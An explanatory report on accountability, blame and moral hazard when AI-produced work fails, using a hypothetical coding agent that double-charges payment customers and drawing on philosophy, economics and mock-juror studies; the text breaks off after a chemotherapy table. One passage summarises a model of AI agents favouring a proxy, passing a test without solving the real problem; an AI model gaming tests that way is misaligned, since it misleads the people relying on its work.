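# Who is held responsible when AI-produced work fails: accountability, blame and moral hazard

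## Accountability, blame and moral hazard explained

Many organisations now let AI systems write software, reports and decisions, and ask an employee to approve the result before anyone relies on it. When the work fails, the people who have to explain it, take the blame and pay for it are often different, and the person who chose the tool and set the pace of work may not be among them. Philosophers, lawyers, accident researchers and economists have studied parts of this problem, mostly before AI systems could write software.

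In a hypothetical case, a company's online payments team uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software from written instructions. The agent rewrites the code that contacts the bank. If the bank is slow to answer, the new code treats the payment request as failed and sends it again, and sometimes both requests go through. An engineer reads the change for ten minutes and approves it. Her manager requires each engineer to approve a set number of changes a day, which leaves about ten minutes for each change. That weekend the system charges several thousand customers twice.

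Programmers have names for these steps. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a shared code base, showing others which lines it adds and removes. *Approval* is a reviewer's recorded agreement to the change, and many teams require at least one. To *merge* a pull request is to apply it to the shared code, from which the company builds the software its customers use. The approval includes the engineer's name and the time, but the quota isn't recorded anywhere in the pull request.

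| Party | What they chose | What they gained from speed | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The agent, the quota and so the time for each check | Credit for faster delivery | Little, if the inquiry stops at the approval |
| Engineer | To approve after ten minutes | A met quota | Her reputation, perhaps her job |
| Company (the deployer) | To use AI-written code for payments | Lower costs, earlier releases | Refunds, customers, legal claims |
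| Vendor of the agent | How the agent works and on what terms to sell it | Fees | A client, perhaps more |
| Customers | Nothing | Very little | Money until the refund arrives, and any overdraft fees |

### Who explains, who gets blamed, who pays

Being accountable for an outcome means having to explain it and face consequences for it. Blame is the judgment by colleagues, managers or the public that someone is at fault, whether or not they are legally at fault. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or repair it. In the payments case, each can fall on a different party. The manager runs the team and has to explain the double charges to the directors. Colleagues see the engineer's name on the pull request and blame her. The company owes the refunds because a deployer is generally liable to its own customers.

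The political theorist Dennis Thompson distinguishes accountability from responsibility, by which he means having contributed to an outcome. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) argues that people should have to answer for what they contributed to. Penalizing people who did not contribute is unfair and less likely to change how anyone behaves.

"Accountability gap" commonly refers to two opposite failures. In one, a machine causes harm and nobody seems fairly to blame. In the other, people blame someone who had little control over the machine.

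### When nobody seems to be at fault

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, meaning they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. This principle works well for ordinary machines, because the manual describes what the machine will do and so passes control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

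Machines that learn disrupt the usual way of assigning responsibility, because they keep changing their own rules after the manufacturer has sold them. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to the business. Nobody gave the lift a wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted its behaviour. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face harms for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

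A coding agent is only partly like the lift. Its underlying model usually stays fixed between releases, so its behaviour does not change from day to day as the lift's does. But nobody can tell what code a neural network will write by inspecting it, and Matthias gives this opacity as another reason for thinking that programmers have lost control.

Matthias discusses having a person check the output in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. He argues that if every such machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. The payments company does have an expert, but it uses the agent partly to save her time. Matthias allows elsewhere that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons, and the quota comes close to making it so here. The company is left with nominal review, which is approval by a person who lacks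 the time, information or authority to judge the work. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn of nominal review in present-day AI systems in their perspective piece, *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, but do not estimate how common it is.

Other philosophers think the responsibility gap is an illusion, because people chose to deploy the machine. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) compare the user of an autonomous system to a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. They hold her responsible even though she had no control of the car during the seizure, because she knew the risk, could weigh it and decided to drive. On their account, a person is responsible for a harm if they helped cause it, made a free decision and knew, or should have known, what might go wrong. General knowledge of the risk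 is enough, so the user of a self-driving car need only know that cars hit cyclists, not when a crash will happen. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) takes a stronger position and calls the gap "a mirage". It argues that software of this kind cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with the people who design, deploy and operate the system.

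Those who see a responsibility gap reply that being responsible for taking a risk is different from being responsible for a particular harm that results. Matthias grants that a manufacturer who failed to advertise a lift's dangers might be at fault for selling it. That still does not make the manufacturer responsible for what the lift did on a particular occasion. Knowing how often a machine fails does not let anyone control when it fails, and there may have been no safer machine to choose. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the point to AI agents, arguing that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control of what an agent does, which makes it hard to blame any one of them.

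Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) take an intermediate position in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They argue that whoever sets an agent to work owes others an answer for what it does, even without being at fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. They call this "strict moral answerability". It closes part of the gap in responsibility because its conditions are weaker than those for blame.

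The objection seems right about the double charges, judged by standards of foresight that don't depend on my own. Charging a customer twice is a familiar fault in payment software, and anyone who lets an agent rewrite such code can foresee it.

So somebody at the company is responsible, but it is harder to say who. Lauwaert and Oimann point to the user, such as the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, but several people at a company could be called the user. Their reasons apply most strongly to the manager, who could weigh speed against risk and was free to decide otherwise. The engineer had less to decide, but she still bears some blame because she could have refused to approve the change, though she would have missed her quota.

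### When the nearest person takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails, which protects the technology's reputation instead of the human.

Elish, an anthropologist, built on earlier research with a co-author into twentieth-century lawsuits over aircraft autopilots. A US federal rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it. The rule stayed the same for decades while autopilots took over most of the flying.

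Her main aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the computer stopped protecting the plane against a stall. Two fairly junior pilots, who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, suddenly had to fly this one. One pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At one point the plane's angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the correct move, then set the warning off again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

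French investigators listed the system's feedback, the crew's training and the crew's responses among the causes. American news reports led with the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane.

Certification made the pilots' position worse. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and no certificate covers how the two work together during the handover. By that standard, only the pilot can be at fault when the handover fails. The payments case is similar. If the agent's code passed its tests and the company's procedure called for one approval, only the engineer's judgment can be faulted.

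Elish found the same pattern outside aviation, in press coverage of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Headlines blamed the operators, whose control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. By the time the story came out, inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians had had almost no way to tell that anything was wrong. Elish infers that crumple zones are most likely to appear just after a highly publicised accident. It also seems to matter whether the operator had a visible chance to step in, as the engineer did at a timestamped moment.

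A few famous accidents can show that this happens, but not how often. Elish also limits her claim to public perceptions of fault, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. Those perceptions can form quickly. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and declined to rule out charges against the safety driver. Federal investigators then reported that Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's own safety features were off while that software was driving. By May 2019, according to MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019), Uber was clear of criminal liability, but the driver still faced possible charges.

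All of this can happen without anyone planning it. Elish writes that a person can become a crumple zone "accidentally or intentionally". But some firms do deflect blame on purpose. *No One to Blame* (2026), an interview study of people who work on AI, describes how disclaimers, terms of service and design choices shift blame to other firms, end users or the AI system itself.

People can also fill a responsibility gap by blaming the nearest operator, who then becomes a crumple zone. Elish describes how this happens but does not try to explain why gaps arise. Matthias had also worried about this, and wanted society to address the gap to avoid "the injustice of holding men responsible" for machines they could not control.

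### Too many hands

Sometimes many people are at fault, and it is hard to determine each person's share of the blame. Thompson gave this difficulty its standard treatment in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), calling it "the problem of many hands". Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had put no lights in the captain's cabin. Because several people were responsible, the case differs from a responsibility gap, in which no responsible person can be found.

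Using AI adds participants to the work, which can make responsibility harder to assign. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which AI agents do much of the reviewing and only a human may merge changes. It acknowledges that a developer may trust a confident but misleading security report and approve the change, and that it is then difficult to say who is liable for the breach. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), which surveyed expectations about the future of review, argues that developers stay formally accountable while it becomes less clear who has actually evaluated the code.

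Thompson advises describing the failure more narrowly. "Customers paid twice" has many possible causes, but "nobody tested what happens when the bank is slow" and "the quota left ten minutes for a change to payment code" each point to someone responsible. A manager can't plead ignorance of the particular bug, because Thompson expects competent officials to anticipate common patterns of error. He concedes that the harm may still exceed what individuals can fairly answer for, so he would appoint overseers in advance to watch how the organisation works and change it where necessary.

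Thompson wants overseers of this kind to have independence and information. Naming an approver on every pull request may seem to create such an overseer, but the engineer in that role cannot change the quota and so has limited independence.

### Moral hazard

Unlike blame, which follows a failure, moral hazard concerns what people do beforehand when they expect someone else to bear part of the loss. *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (Baker, 1996) traces the term to nineteenth-century fire insurers, who used it to mean a mixture of bad character and temptation. They also called certain people "moral hazards" and refused to insure them.

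The economist Kenneth Arrow brought the term "moral hazard" into health economics in 1963. He used it for the fact that insured people use more health care for a given illness than uninsured people do, according to *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance* by Grignon, Hurley and colleagues. Mark Pauly objected to the term's moral overtones in 1968. A patient who pays less at the point of use will naturally use more, since the cost falls on everyone who buys the insurance. Pauly attributed this to "rational economic behavior", not "moral perfidy", in a passage reprinted in Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*. Economists have mostly followed him, and this report uses the term to describe incentives, without implying anything about character.

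Arrow accepted Pauly's point that full insurance may not be best, but he still thought that trust and social obligation shape behaviour alongside prices. The disagreement matters for reviewers and managers, who may take care out of professional pride when they have no money at stake. Baker argues that economists exaggerate how much real insurance changes what people do.

Another reason for caution in applying the idea outside medicine is that Arrow and Pauly were writing about how much people spend once they are ill, while the payments case is about whether people take care beforehand. Grignon and colleagues report that health economists have little evidence on whether people take such care. They argue, plausibly, that the effect may be small in health because no policy covers the pain of being ill, so insured people still have good reason to avoid it.

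The manager has less reason to be cautious, because the engineer's approval can protect him as an insurance policy would. If he expects the inquiry to blame only her and the company to pay the refunds, he can raise the quota and get credit for speed at little risk to himself. How much this changes his decision depends on the share of the loss he still bears. He may believe that ten minutes is enough, and he has little reason to check.

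## How an unequal share of the loss changes decisions

A simple model shows how much the manager's small share of the loss could matter. Suppose that 2% of the agent's changes contain a serious defect, and that a defect costs $50,000 if it reaches customers. An unreviewed change then has an expected loss of $1,000. Review costs $2 a minute in engineers' time. Reviewers find obvious defects quickly and subtle ones slowly, so suppose that the probability of a defect surviving t minutes of review is e^(−t/20), which is about 61% after ten minutes, 37% after twenty and 5% after an hour.

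These figures are illustrative, but the shape of the curve is a common choice. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives the same form for the chance that a worker catches an AI system's mistake.

Now let the person who decides how long to review bear a share *s* of any loss, and the whole cost of the review. That person wants to make this sum as small as possible:

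1000·s·e^(−t/20) + 2t

One more minute of review costs $2 and saves the person 50·s·e^(−t/20) dollars. Continuing is worthwhile until the two amounts are equal, at t = 20·ln(25s).

| Share of the loss | Minutes of review | Cost of review | Expected loss from escaped defects | Total cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64 | $129 | $40 | $169 |
| 50% | 51 | $101 | $80 | $181 |
| 25% | 37 | $73 | $160 | $233 |
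| 10% | 18 | $37 | $400 | $437 |
| 4% or less | 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The last column counts everyone's losses. Halving the share adds only $12 to it, because the final minutes of a long review find very little. Most of the increase comes at the bottom of the table, where someone who bears 4% of the loss doesn't review at all. Even the first minute of review, which saves about $50 overall, saves that person no more than the $2 it costs. So a decision-maker can behave fairly well without bearing the whole loss, but a token share may have no effect.

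The formula's result depends on a person's share of the loss relative to their share of the cost of review. Someone who bore a tenth of both would still choose 64 minutes, because both parts of the sum would shrink by the same factor. But the manager bears most of the cost of slow reviews and little of the loss.

Huang and colleagues study a wider choice, in which a worker can do a task herself, hand it to an AI system and check the result, or hand it over unchecked. The employer gains more from success and loses more from failure than the worker does. In their main example, the AI system is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%, yet some workers who are bad at spotting its errors still do best for themselves by delegating. Small differences in checking ability can also make a worker switch abruptly from one option to another. These results don't depend on laziness or too much trust in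 the machine, because the workers in the model judge the odds correctly and respond to their own stakes.

### When someone else sets the time

In the payments case, the manager's quota limits the review to ten minutes, which leaves about $607 of expected loss per change. Adding $20 for the engineer's time brings the total to $627, compared with $169 for a review of the best length.

Blaming the reviewer more does not help, because she gets ten minutes however much of the loss she bears. She would want 32 minutes if she bore 20% of it and 64 if she bore all of it. Blame changes behaviour only where the person who bears it has a choice. The reviewer can still choose how to use her ten minutes, and one who expected no consequences might skim or approve everything unread. Getting her to use the full ten minutes saves $393 of expected loss for $20. In the model, bearing about 7% of the loss is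 enough to make her do so, and a larger share has no further benefit.

Ten minutes is also what the manager would choose for himself if he bore about 7% of the loss and all the cost of review. But a manager who bore the full loss and valued time more highly could set the same quota. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on running such agents, points out that review capacity does not grow just because a fleet of agents can produce more patches. If each minute spent on one change holds up other valuable work, that minute costs more than $2. At $10 a minute the best review lasts 32 minutes, and at about $30 a minute it lasts ten. The quota is defensible if delay was that expensive, and the manager should have to show that it was.

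The company pays the refunds, so it has good reason to want a sensible quota. If it could freely charge the manager for all the losses his choices cause, it would hardly matter whom outsiders blamed first, because the company would pass the cost to whoever could prevent the loss. In practice, he can't pay, the company can't easily tell who was careless, and it has already told him to care about speed.

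### Losses with a ceiling

An employee can lose a bonus, a job and some reputation. Beyond that, a larger disaster costs him little more than a smaller one.

Capping someone's losses weakens their care and can also make bad bets attractive to them. A bet with an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 150 loses 25 on average, so anyone who bears the full result should refuse it. But someone who can lose at most 50 gains 25 on average from the same bet. Other people cover the remaining 100 when it fails, so they lose 50 on average.

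The person whose loss is capped doesn't mind if the total possible loss grows from 150 to 1,500. He would even prefer an even chance of gaining 120 or losing 500, because on average he gains 35 from it, although the bet loses 190 overall. Someone with a proportional share, such as a tenth of both the gains and the losses, would turn down both bets.

The manager faces a choice of this kind when he decides whether to let the agent work on payment code. He could confine it to internal reports, where mistakes would do little harm but success wouldn't get him promoted. Payment code would bring him more credit if all goes well, and the most he can lose is his job, however much damage a failure does.

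The same arithmetic applies to firms and individuals who owe damages. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses people who are "judgment proof", or unable to pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage and spend too little on making it safe.

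Shavell proves that under strict liability, where people pay for the harm they cause no matter how careful they were, people with assets below a certain level take no care, and above that level care rises with assets. The review model shows the same pattern. Someone who owns $5,000 can lose only $5,000 from a $50,000 defect, so their effective share is 10% and they review for 18 minutes. Someone who owns $2,000 or less skips the review.

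In Shavell's analysis, a negligence rule, under which people pay only if they took less than proper care, works better than strict liability. Taking proper care removes the liability entirely under a negligence rule, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. Suppose a court treated a 64-minute review as proper care. On the figures above, and ignoring any dislike of risk, someone with about $18,400 would do the full review to escape liability, but would stop after about 44 minutes under strict liability. People with much less would still choose a shorter review and risk being held liable.

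That ranking depends on Shavell's assumption that care takes effort but doesn't reduce a person's assets. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* revisits the analysis and finds that strict liability produces more care when care costs money. A company pays its reviewers, so the case for a negligence rule is weaker for a company than for a person who works for herself.

Insurance may not solve the problem, because the people whose assets fall furthest short of the harm they could cause have the least reason to buy it. If Shavell's person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that somebody else would otherwise have borne. Requiring people to insure helps if the insurer can see how careful they are, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that it can make them less careful if the insurer cannot.

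Shavell's problem describes the payments company's employees, and perhaps the vendor, better than the company itself, which can probably afford a weekend of refunds. A start-up vendor with little capital that sells agents for payment code to hundreds of firms resembles the utility, because a single fault could cost its clients far more than the start-up owns.

### Judging care from results

The company could still use penalties that its employees can afford, such as a lost bonus. It would then have to infer from a failure who was careless.

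Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied an employer who sees a worker's results but not the worker's effort. Paying for results encourages effort but also exposes the worker to luck, and the employer must pay a worker who dislikes risk extra to accept it. Holmström found that further information allows a better contract for both of them if and only if it adds to what the employer can already infer from the result about the worker's action. This is now known as the informativeness principle.

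Let *x* be the result, *y* the extra information and *a* the worker's action. The extra information is worthless when the joint probability of *x* and *y* can be written as g(x, y)·h(x, a). Only h depends on *a*, and h does not include *y*, so anyone who knows *x* learns nothing more about *a* from *y*.

A failure is much weaker evidence of carelessness when the quota leaves the engineer little time for review. Suppose a defect has escaped, and the investigator started out thinking it equally likely that she used all her time or approved the change unread. If she was allowed ten minutes, a defect gets past a full review 61% as often as it gets past no review, so the failure raises the probability that she approved the change unread only from 50% to 62%. If she had been allowed 64 minutes, the same failure would have raised it to 96%.

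Colleagues who see the engineer's name on the pull request but don't know about the quota may judge her as though she had had the hour. Knowing about the quota would help them interpret the result, even though it isn't direct evidence of her effort. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explains that information about outside influences is valuable for this reason. The quota is also direct evidence of what the manager did. Since the pull request does not record the quota, an inquiry that examines only the pull request will be too hard on the engineer and too easy on the manager.

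In Holmström's example, a repairman looks after a machine that can break because of parts he maintains or because of a part he cannot control. If the employer can find out which part failed, the best contract pays him more when the fault lay outside his control. If the employer cannot find out, getting the same effort from him costs more. In the payments case, the engineer should fare better if a fault in the bank's own system caused the double charges than if the code she approved did.

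The principle also bears on how heavily to punish a reviewer after a large failure. Holmström considers an insured person whose precautions affect whether an accident happens but not how much damage it does. That person should pay a fixed amount per accident, and an insurer that doesn't mind risk should cover all the damage. Similarly, the engineer's review affects whether the bug gets through, but has little effect on whether it hits three hundred customers or thirty thousand. The number of customers affected is not evidence of how careful she was, so it should not affect her penalty. It may well be evidence of how careful the manager was, if he could have released the change to a few customers first.

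The company can do all this without watching everyone all the time. Holmström shows that investigating only after a bad result also yields useful information, and may be worth more than constant monitoring once the employer counts the cost. After the double charges, the company could check how many changes the engineer had to approve that day, and whether anyone had tested what happens when the bank is slow.

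Holmström's result leaves out the cost of collecting information and the size of the benefit, and he did not claim that every informative record is worth keeping. Dye and Sridharan (2005), in *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, describe a setting in which whether a measure belongs in a contract depends on the severity of the incentive problem as well as on how informative the measure is. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014) finds that the gain from more precise measures can shrink towards zero as the incentive problem weakens. In the payments case, however, the incentive problem is not weak, and a record of the quota costs little to keep.

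### Measured speed and unmeasured care

The company counts approved changes because they are easy to count, but it has no comparable measure of how carefully someone read them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that the volume of AI-written code that passes human review doesn't show how thoroughly people reviewed it, or whether the reviewer ever changed the outcome.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why this imbalance is dangerous. In their model, a worker divides limited time between two tasks, and the employer can reward each task only to the extent that it can be measured. A stronger reward for the measured task makes the worker put more effort into it, partly by taking attention away from the unmeasured one. The paper opens with the example of a proposal to pay teachers according to test scores, which critics feared would lead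 teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

Suppose the company pays the engineer α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + β, where x₁ is the number of changes she approves, x₂ is a noisy measure of her care, and β is a fixed salary. Suppose also that she minds only how much she works in total, not how she divides her time. If α₁ is larger than α₂, she puts all her effort into volume. To get both volume and care, the company has to set the two rates equal. When care is hard to measure, a high α₂ would make her pay depend largely on luck, so both rates have to be low. If the company cannot measure care at all, it should set both rates to zero and pay her only the fixed salary.

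She may still work on a fixed salary. The model allows for people who would choose to do some work without a bonus, and it assumes they will divide their time sensibly once nothing pushes them towards volume. This is an assumption about professional pride, like the one Arrow defended against Pauly, and it will suit some teams better than others.

The payments company can get more careful reviews by rewarding care, which is difficult, or by rewarding speed less. Holmström stresses the second, because when quantity is rewarded less, a worker gives up less by attending to quality. The company could relax its quota without finding a way to measure care. His lecture cites the American bank Wells Fargo, where managers under daily sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

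Another remedy is to redesign jobs. Holmström and Milgrom find that it helps to put easily measured tasks in one job and poorly measured tasks in another. One engineer could then work with the agent to produce changes, for which speed is a fair measure, while another reviews them on a fixed salary with no daily target. Holmström and Milgrom also find that each task should be the responsibility of one person, but in their model that person decides how much attention to give it. The finding therefore doesn't support naming an approver on every pull request, because the engineer named doesn't make that decision.

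### When the penalty is too heavy

So far the engineer has approved every change she found no defect in. She can also reject such a change, and a frightened reviewer may reject good work.

Suppose a working change is worth $2,000 to the company. The engineer spends her ten minutes on it and finds nothing, which lowers the probability of a defect from 2% to about 1.2%. The expected loss is now a little over $600, so the company gains almost $1,400 on average if she approves. For her, approval is worth perhaps $20 because it brings her closer to her quota, but she expects to lose a $5,000 bonus if the change fails. A 1.2% chance of that loss costs her about $61 on average, so she refuses. She would refuse every other change like it, although nearly 99 in 100 of them are sound.

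Her penalty is only a tenth of the harm, but it is too heavy because she receives only a hundredth of the benefit. A reviewer who took 1% of both the gain and the loss would approve. Whoever sets the penalty therefore has to consider what the reviewer gains from approving as well as the damage she might let through.

More time would also solve the problem. If a 64-minute review finds nothing, the probability of a defect is below 0.1% and her expected penalty is about $4, so she approves. Under the same penalty, a reviewer who has enough time will check properly, while one who has none will block the work or look for another job. In the payments case, the risk of missing her quota pushes her to approve instead. She may approve bad changes or refuse good ones, depending on whether the quota or the penalty worries her more that week.

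Both earlier theories allow for excessive caution. Shavell notes that people who dislike risk and can pay for the whole harm would presumably take more than the efficient amount of care. Holmström and Milgrom describe a worker who owns his equipment and may use it too cautiously, to protect its value. The usual real-world example is the doctor who orders unnecessary tests for fear of a lawsuit.

### Verification across a whole market

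Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the idea from one firm to an economy in which many firms deploy AI agents. They expect AI to make work ever cheaper to produce, while checking it still takes scarce expert time. Firms will be tempted to use unchecked work, keep the savings, and leave other people with much of the risk.

In their model each firm chooses an amount of verification effort, *v*. One firm's effort also helps the others, by creating precedents, tools and shared knowledge about safety. The firm stops where

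κ′(v) = θ · (1 − τ) · L · ∂S/∂V

The left side is the cost of a little more effort, which rises with the firm's effort. On the right, *L* is the amount of AI work in use, and 1 − τ is the fraction of it that departs from what people intended. *S* is the share of the work that people can reliably verify, and ∂S/∂V is how much that share rises per unit of *V*, the total effort of all firms. θ is the fraction of society's loss that the firm bears, and it plays the same role as *s* in the review model.

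A planner who cared about everyone would set θ at 1. Any smaller value lowers the right side, so firms verify too little. As θ approaches zero, so does effort. In the review model, effort reaches zero sooner, when the share falls to 4%, because even the first minute of checking has a definite cost in that model. Catalini and colleagues add that buyers won't pay extra for checked work if they can't tell it from unchecked work, so careful suppliers lose business to careless ones.

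The condition does not quite follow from the set-up. The model has a continuum of firms, which means infinitely many, each too small to affect the total. If a firm's effort pays off only by raising the total, the firm gains nothing from it and should choose zero effort, even when θ is 1. The published condition treats each firm as though its own effort shifted the whole market. It is best understood as a reduced form, a plausible summary of how firms respond to liability that the model does not derive from their individual interests.

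The equation combines two reasons a firm may check too little. The firm may escape the losses its own work causes, which liability can correct. It may also ignore the benefit its checking brings to other firms. Full liability for its own failures would not fix this second problem, because the firm would still earn nothing from the safety knowledge it gives its rivals. Shared testing tools or public funding would address that problem more directly.

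Another part of the paper avoids the difficulty by letting a firm's verification budget, *B*, determine how much of its own work it can check. The firm minimises

C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − S(B))L

where C(B) is what it spends on verification and ℓ is the price it pays for unverified failures. This is close to the review model, with ℓ in place of *s*. The best budget rises with liability and with the amount of AI work in use. It falls as the AI becomes better at doing what people intended.

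That last result matters because AI systems are improving. If the defect rate in the review model fell from 2% to 0.2%, a person who bore the whole loss would cut the review from 64 minutes to 18. The share of the loss below which a person would stop reviewing would rise from 4% to 40%. Each unreviewed change would carry an expected loss of only $100, so the waste per change would be much smaller than before, but the total could still grow if the company merged many more changes.

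Catalini and colleagues do not estimate their model from data. The core version takes wages and verification budgets as given, and the full treatment of several extensions, including the one on liability, is left for a later draft. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (June 2026) still described the study as a working paper. The model gives reasons to expect too little verification where firms escape the losses, but it cannot show how large the shortfall is.

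More verification may not always help. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents care partly about the firm's profit and partly about a proxy, such as passing a test without solving the real problem. If every firm spends more on verification, agents do more useful work, firms want more staff to go with it, and wages rise. Higher wages make the useful work less profitable, so the agents put more effort into the proxy again. Extra verification alone need not make people better off, although moving some money from AI capacity to verification can. The result depends on agents responding to the firm's profits, which is a strong assumption for a coding agent. Pinter also has no direct measurements, and asked AI models to suggest plausible values for the simplest version of the model.

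Catalini and colleagues predict that if the law or the market makes failures expensive, vendors will stop competing on what their agents can do, which rivals can match, and will compete instead on underwriting capacity, the ability to promise a result and pay if it goes wrong. A vendor would need enough capital to honour the promise and good enough records of past failures to price it. The researchers expect the best experts to gather in a few large firms that have both. But vendors would have little reason to sell this protection if their clients didn't bear the losses.

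Such a promise would also move the moral hazard to the payments company. If the vendor covered double charges, the company would have less reason to review the agent's code, and its manager could raise the quota again. The vendor would have to find out how the company reviews changes, or set every client's price as if that client barely reviewed them.

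## Experiments on whom observers blame

In the payments case, the manager's risk in setting a high quota depends partly on whom other people would blame for the double charges. Elish's accident histories suggest they would blame the engineer. Experiments can test how much the machine's presence changes people's judgment. Researchers give people an account of a failure, vary one detail at random, such as whether an AI system took part, and compare their judgments. Most experiments use vignettes, short written accounts of invented cases, but some let participants reward or fine each other with real money. The presence of an AI system makes people harsher towards the human in some experiments and more lenient in others.

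### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

In 2025 Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues published a mock-juror experiment in the journal NEJM AI. In one case, 652 US adults judged a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, 682 judged one who had missed a cancer. Both radiologists faced a lawsuit. Participants read one of five versions, which differed only in what they learned about an AI system. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* gives these results for the brain bleed:

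| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and its error rate was disclosed | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The fifth group read that the AI had found the bleed and was also told the AI's error rate. Bernstein says that disclosing the error rate increases sympathy for radiologists who contradict the AI.

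With about 130 people in each group, a gap of less than roughly 12 points could easily be chance. So there is no clear evidence that observers blamed the radiologist less when the AI also missed the bleed. They blamed the radiologist much more when the AI caught it, although the radiologist had missed the same bleed in every version.

The error rate in the third row is the share of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong. Bernstein thinks disclosing the AI's error rate helps radiologists because people otherwise assume that AI gets everything right. That explains why disclosure would help a radiologist who contradicts the AI. The benefit to one who agreed with it is less obvious, since a known error rate is also a reason to look harder. Perhaps participants inferred that a scan must have been difficult to read if a usually reliable system got it wrong.

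None of the five versions had a human colleague spot the bleed. Jurors might be equally harsh on a radiologist who ignored a colleague's correct warning, in which case the result would not be specific to AI.

Bernstein's team next tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects blame. All 282 participants in the follow-up read that the AI had correctly flagged the scan, that the radiologist saw no bleeding, and that the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and in the other the radiologist read it both before and after. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read it twice. The 53% is close to the 56%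 who sided with the patient in the first experiment when no AI was used.

The extra reading did not help the patient, because the radiologist reached the same wrong answer twice, but it gave jurors some evidence of care. The comparison changes both the number of readings and whether the radiologist formed a view before seeing the AI's, so a hospital that wanted to protect its staff couldn't tell which change to pay for.

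These results also give radiologists a reason never to disagree with the AI. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, a co-author of the study, warns that if a radiologist disagrees with the AI and turns out to be wrong, the disagreement will be used against them. Patients then undergo unnecessary scans and follow-up care. In the review model, a heavy penalty produces the same excessive caution.

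*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) began a separate line of research by asking 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to Germany. In the scenario, a cancer patient is harmed after a doctor chooses either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

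| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

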